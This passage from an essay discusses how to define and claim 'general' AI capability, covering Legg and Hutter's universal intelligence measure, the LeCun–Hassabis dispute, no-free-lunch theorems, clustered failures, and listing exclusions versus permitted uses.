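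Goldfeder and colleagues also favour speed of learning. Their proposed goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is a system that can learn to outdo people at anything people do and learn useful tasks that people can't do. They fault several rival definitions because nobody could list all the tasks to test, and they call speed of learning a clear measure. But testers would still have to choose which tasks the system must learn, and Goldfeder and colleagues don't define "useful".

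**All computable environments.** Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for people, animals and any machine. They rejected a scale like IQ, which ranks people against a group, because some machines could be vastly better than others and the group would keep changing as technology improved. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and make the range as wide as possible. In symbols, an agent's score is

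Υ = Σ 2^(−K(e)) × V(e),

where the sum covers every environment e that a computer program could produce, V(e) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, and K(e) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 20 bits to describe counts 1/1,024 as much as one that takes 10.

This account excludes no environment, so an envelope seems to contradict it more than any other. Yet a customer would learn almost nothing from a high score. A program that simulated a Polish law office would have to contain Polish grammar and a good deal of Polish law, which would make it so long that its weight would be almost zero. An agent could fail in every such office and its score would barely drop. The weights also act as a task distribution, so even this measure depends on an assumption about which tasks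 matter.

The measure is also only a theoretical definition, so it cannot be used directly, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that the formula also works with a smaller set of environments. But whoever chooses that set has written part of an envelope. Shane Legg later helped write the levels of AGI, which leave out the infinite sum and compare systems with skilled adults.

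Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, reject generality as a goal. They count eight meanings of the word in machine learning research, including a variety of tasks, a variety of inputs, success on unfamiliar data and a general way of representing information inside the system. A model that writes captions for photographs, films and sound recordings is general in the sense that it accepts varied inputs, but not in the sense that it does varied tasks.

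They also describe a trap they call "generality debt", in which researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, which creates more work later. They cite the researchers Gebru and Torres, who argue that engineers can't easily test a system under "standard operating conditions" if its makers advertise it as able to learn and act in any environment. If an envelope and a claim of generality conflict, Gebru and Torres would give up the claim rather than the envelope, because engineers need defined conditions for testing.

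Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that the levels of AGI avoid some of these problems, but they still want researchers to pursue many specific goals. Their argument is mainly about research goals and doesn't address how a company should describe a model that already accepts nearly any request. Customers would still give the model unexpected work if the company stopped calling it general.

### LeCun and Hassabis

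The best-known attack on generality came from Turing Award winner Yann LeCun. In December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people think their own intelligence is general, but "it's simply an illusion". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes his subsequent argument with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

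LeCun's main example was chess. He said people play it badly compared with computers because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning, but argued that a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In his view, brains and today's large AI models both come close to this. He also thought it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

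LeCun answered at greater length in February 2026 as one of Goldfeder's co-authors. They write that even if the brain could compute anything in principle, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They add that people feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

Chess is weak evidence for LeCun's side. People perform worse than machines at chess, but that doesn't show that people can do only a few kinds of task. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen loses to a computer program, but unlike the program, he can also cook dinner and explain his moves to a child.

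Hassabis's theoretical argument can't distinguish general systems from narrow ones, because an ordinary laptop with unlimited time and memory could also run any computable program, including a learning program. By assuming "enough time, memory and data", the argument also leaves out the limits that customers most need to know about.

LeCun and Hassabis both accept that a finite system must specialise, and neither thinks that people can solve every possible problem. They disagree mostly about whether a system that specialises in the wide range of things people do should be called general. A developer could write the same envelope for that system whichever of them was right.

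### The no-free-lunch argument

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorems, which they credit to a 1997 paper by Wolpert and Macready. According to these theorems, no method of learning or searching is better than any other on average across all possible problems. If that ruled out general intelligence, there would be no point in asking how to describe it.

In a small example of the argument, a bus was late on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and a system has to predict whether it will be late on Thursday and Friday. The table gives the number of correct predictions for two possible answers.

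| What happens on Thursday and Friday | Prediction: late, late | Prediction: on time, on time |
|---|---|---|
| Late, late | 2 | 0 |
| Late, on time | 1 | 1 |
| On time, late | 1 | 1 |
| On time, on time | 0 | 2 |
| Average, if all four are equally likely | 1 | 1 |

If all four outcomes are equally likely, the first three days are no help and every method does as well as guessing. But real buses are often late for a reason that lasts all week, such as roadworks. If two more late days have a 40 per cent chance and each of the other outcomes has 20 per cent, a method that learns from the past does better. It predicts "late, late" and gets 1.2 days right on average, while predicting "on time, on time" gets 0.8.

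The theorems therefore depend on counting every possible pattern equally, including the vast majority that look like random noise. The work people want done has structure. Contracts follow grammar and law, programs follow the rules of a programming language, and the same arithmetic works in a bakery and a bank. The theorems don't limit how many structured tasks one system can learn. All the jobs people have ever been paid to do are a negligible share of the possible patterns, but a system that could learn them would be general enough for any employer.

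Majumdar concludes, more narrowly, that a claim of general learning ability always assumes some structured set of tasks, whether or not anyone states it. This seems right, and it is a reason to write the set down.

In a second version of the argument, Goldfeder and colleagues say that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist will beat it. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but learning to read helps with law, medicine and cooking. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, though it can do harm when they make conflicting demands.

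A specialist may still predict protein shapes better than a system that also folds laundry, but a general system doesn't have to be the best at everything. A family doctor knows less about hearts than a cardiologist and is still useful to patients. The specialist's advantage matters to a customer who needs the best result on one task, and published success rates would help that customer choose.

### Do untested failures matter?

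Because the list of possible tasks is endless, Morris and colleagues propose a benchmark that testers keep extending. If a system passes the great majority of tasks, including new ones, people can treat it as general. It might still fail a test nobody has tried, but Morris and colleagues expect such failures eventually to be "so specialized or atypical as to be practically irrelevant".

Whether that is true depends on how the failures are distributed among users. Suppose a model fails at one request in 10,000, a success rate of 99.99 per cent, and each user sends ten requests a day. If the failures are spread evenly, each user gets one about every three years. But if the model fails only on the work of a profession that makes up one user in 10,000, each person in that profession gets ten failures a day and everyone else gets none.

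Failures are likely to cluster like this because testers tend to add tasks from their own languages and occupations. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AI researchers already leave many communities out when they set goals. A wider group of testers would find more clusters. Rare failures also matter when someone is looking for them, such as a person trying to get around a safety filter.

Morris and colleagues add that individual people also have uneven abilities and are still generally intelligent. This is a good answer both to the claim that one failure disproves generality and to the original objection, because people regularly describe their limits without anybody doubting their intelligence. An employer who sees English and German listed on an applicant's CV learns not to send her contracts in Polish, but doesn't conclude that she lacks general intelligence.

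### Listing exclusions instead of permissions

The objection depends largely on picturing the envelope as a list of permitted uses. A developer could instead claim that a model does whatever skilled adults do, and list the known exceptions. This approach suits the test proposed by Morris and colleagues, who would show that a system is not an AGI at some level by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't. Chollet, quoted by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, similarly suggests that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create benchmarks that are easy for humans and impossible for AI, which would leave the list of exceptions empty.

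The two kinds of list treat unlisted work in opposite ways.

| | List of permitted uses | List of exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| A task that isn't on the list | Outside the claim | Inside the claim |
| Who takes the risk if nobody has tested it | The customer | The developer |
| What the developer gains by testing more | New uses to advertise | Mostly bad news to publish |

An exclusion list leaves room for unplanned work, which is what people want from a general system, and it gets shorter as the system improves. Its main weakness, shown in the last row, is that a developer who doesn't look for failures has none to list, so a short list could mean either an excellent model or very little testing.

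Even an honest developer would miss many failures. In the earlier example of 16,000 combinations of conditions, testing pairs of conditions covered 200 combinations. If the model failed in ten of those, the developer would list ten exclusions. If it failed at the same rate elsewhere, about 790 more combinations would belong on the list, and nobody would know which. A customer who read only the ten exclusions would think the model much more reliable than it was.

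The developer could reduce this problem by publishing, alongside the exclusions, a list of what it tested and the failure rate on a random sample of real requests that no exclusion covers. The customer could then see how much the list of exclusions might be missing. This still wouldn't be enough for work where a single failure could cause serious harm, such as checking drug doses. A list of permitted uses is safer there, because a hospital doesn't want to learn of a missing exclusion through a failure. The same model could have both a broad claim with exclusions for everyday work and a short list of permitted uses with a guaranteed success rate.

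There must also be some number of exclusions at which "general" becomes false. SAE International's J3016 is only partly helpful here, because it treats a deliberate restriction differently from a defect. A Level 5 feature may turn out to fail on a particular road and still be Level 5, but its designers cannot restrict it to dry weather. Hardly anyone designs the limits of a general-purpose model, so most of them are discovered as failures. If those failures never counted against the claim, a developer could keep calling a model general no matter how many it found.

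The developer therefore needs a threshold, such as 90 per cent of tasks, that applies to each group of users as well as overall. A model that excludes the repair of antique clocks could reasonably be called general, because most skilled adults couldn't do that either. A model that works only in English could pass a benchmark written in English, but most of the world's skilled adults work in other languages.
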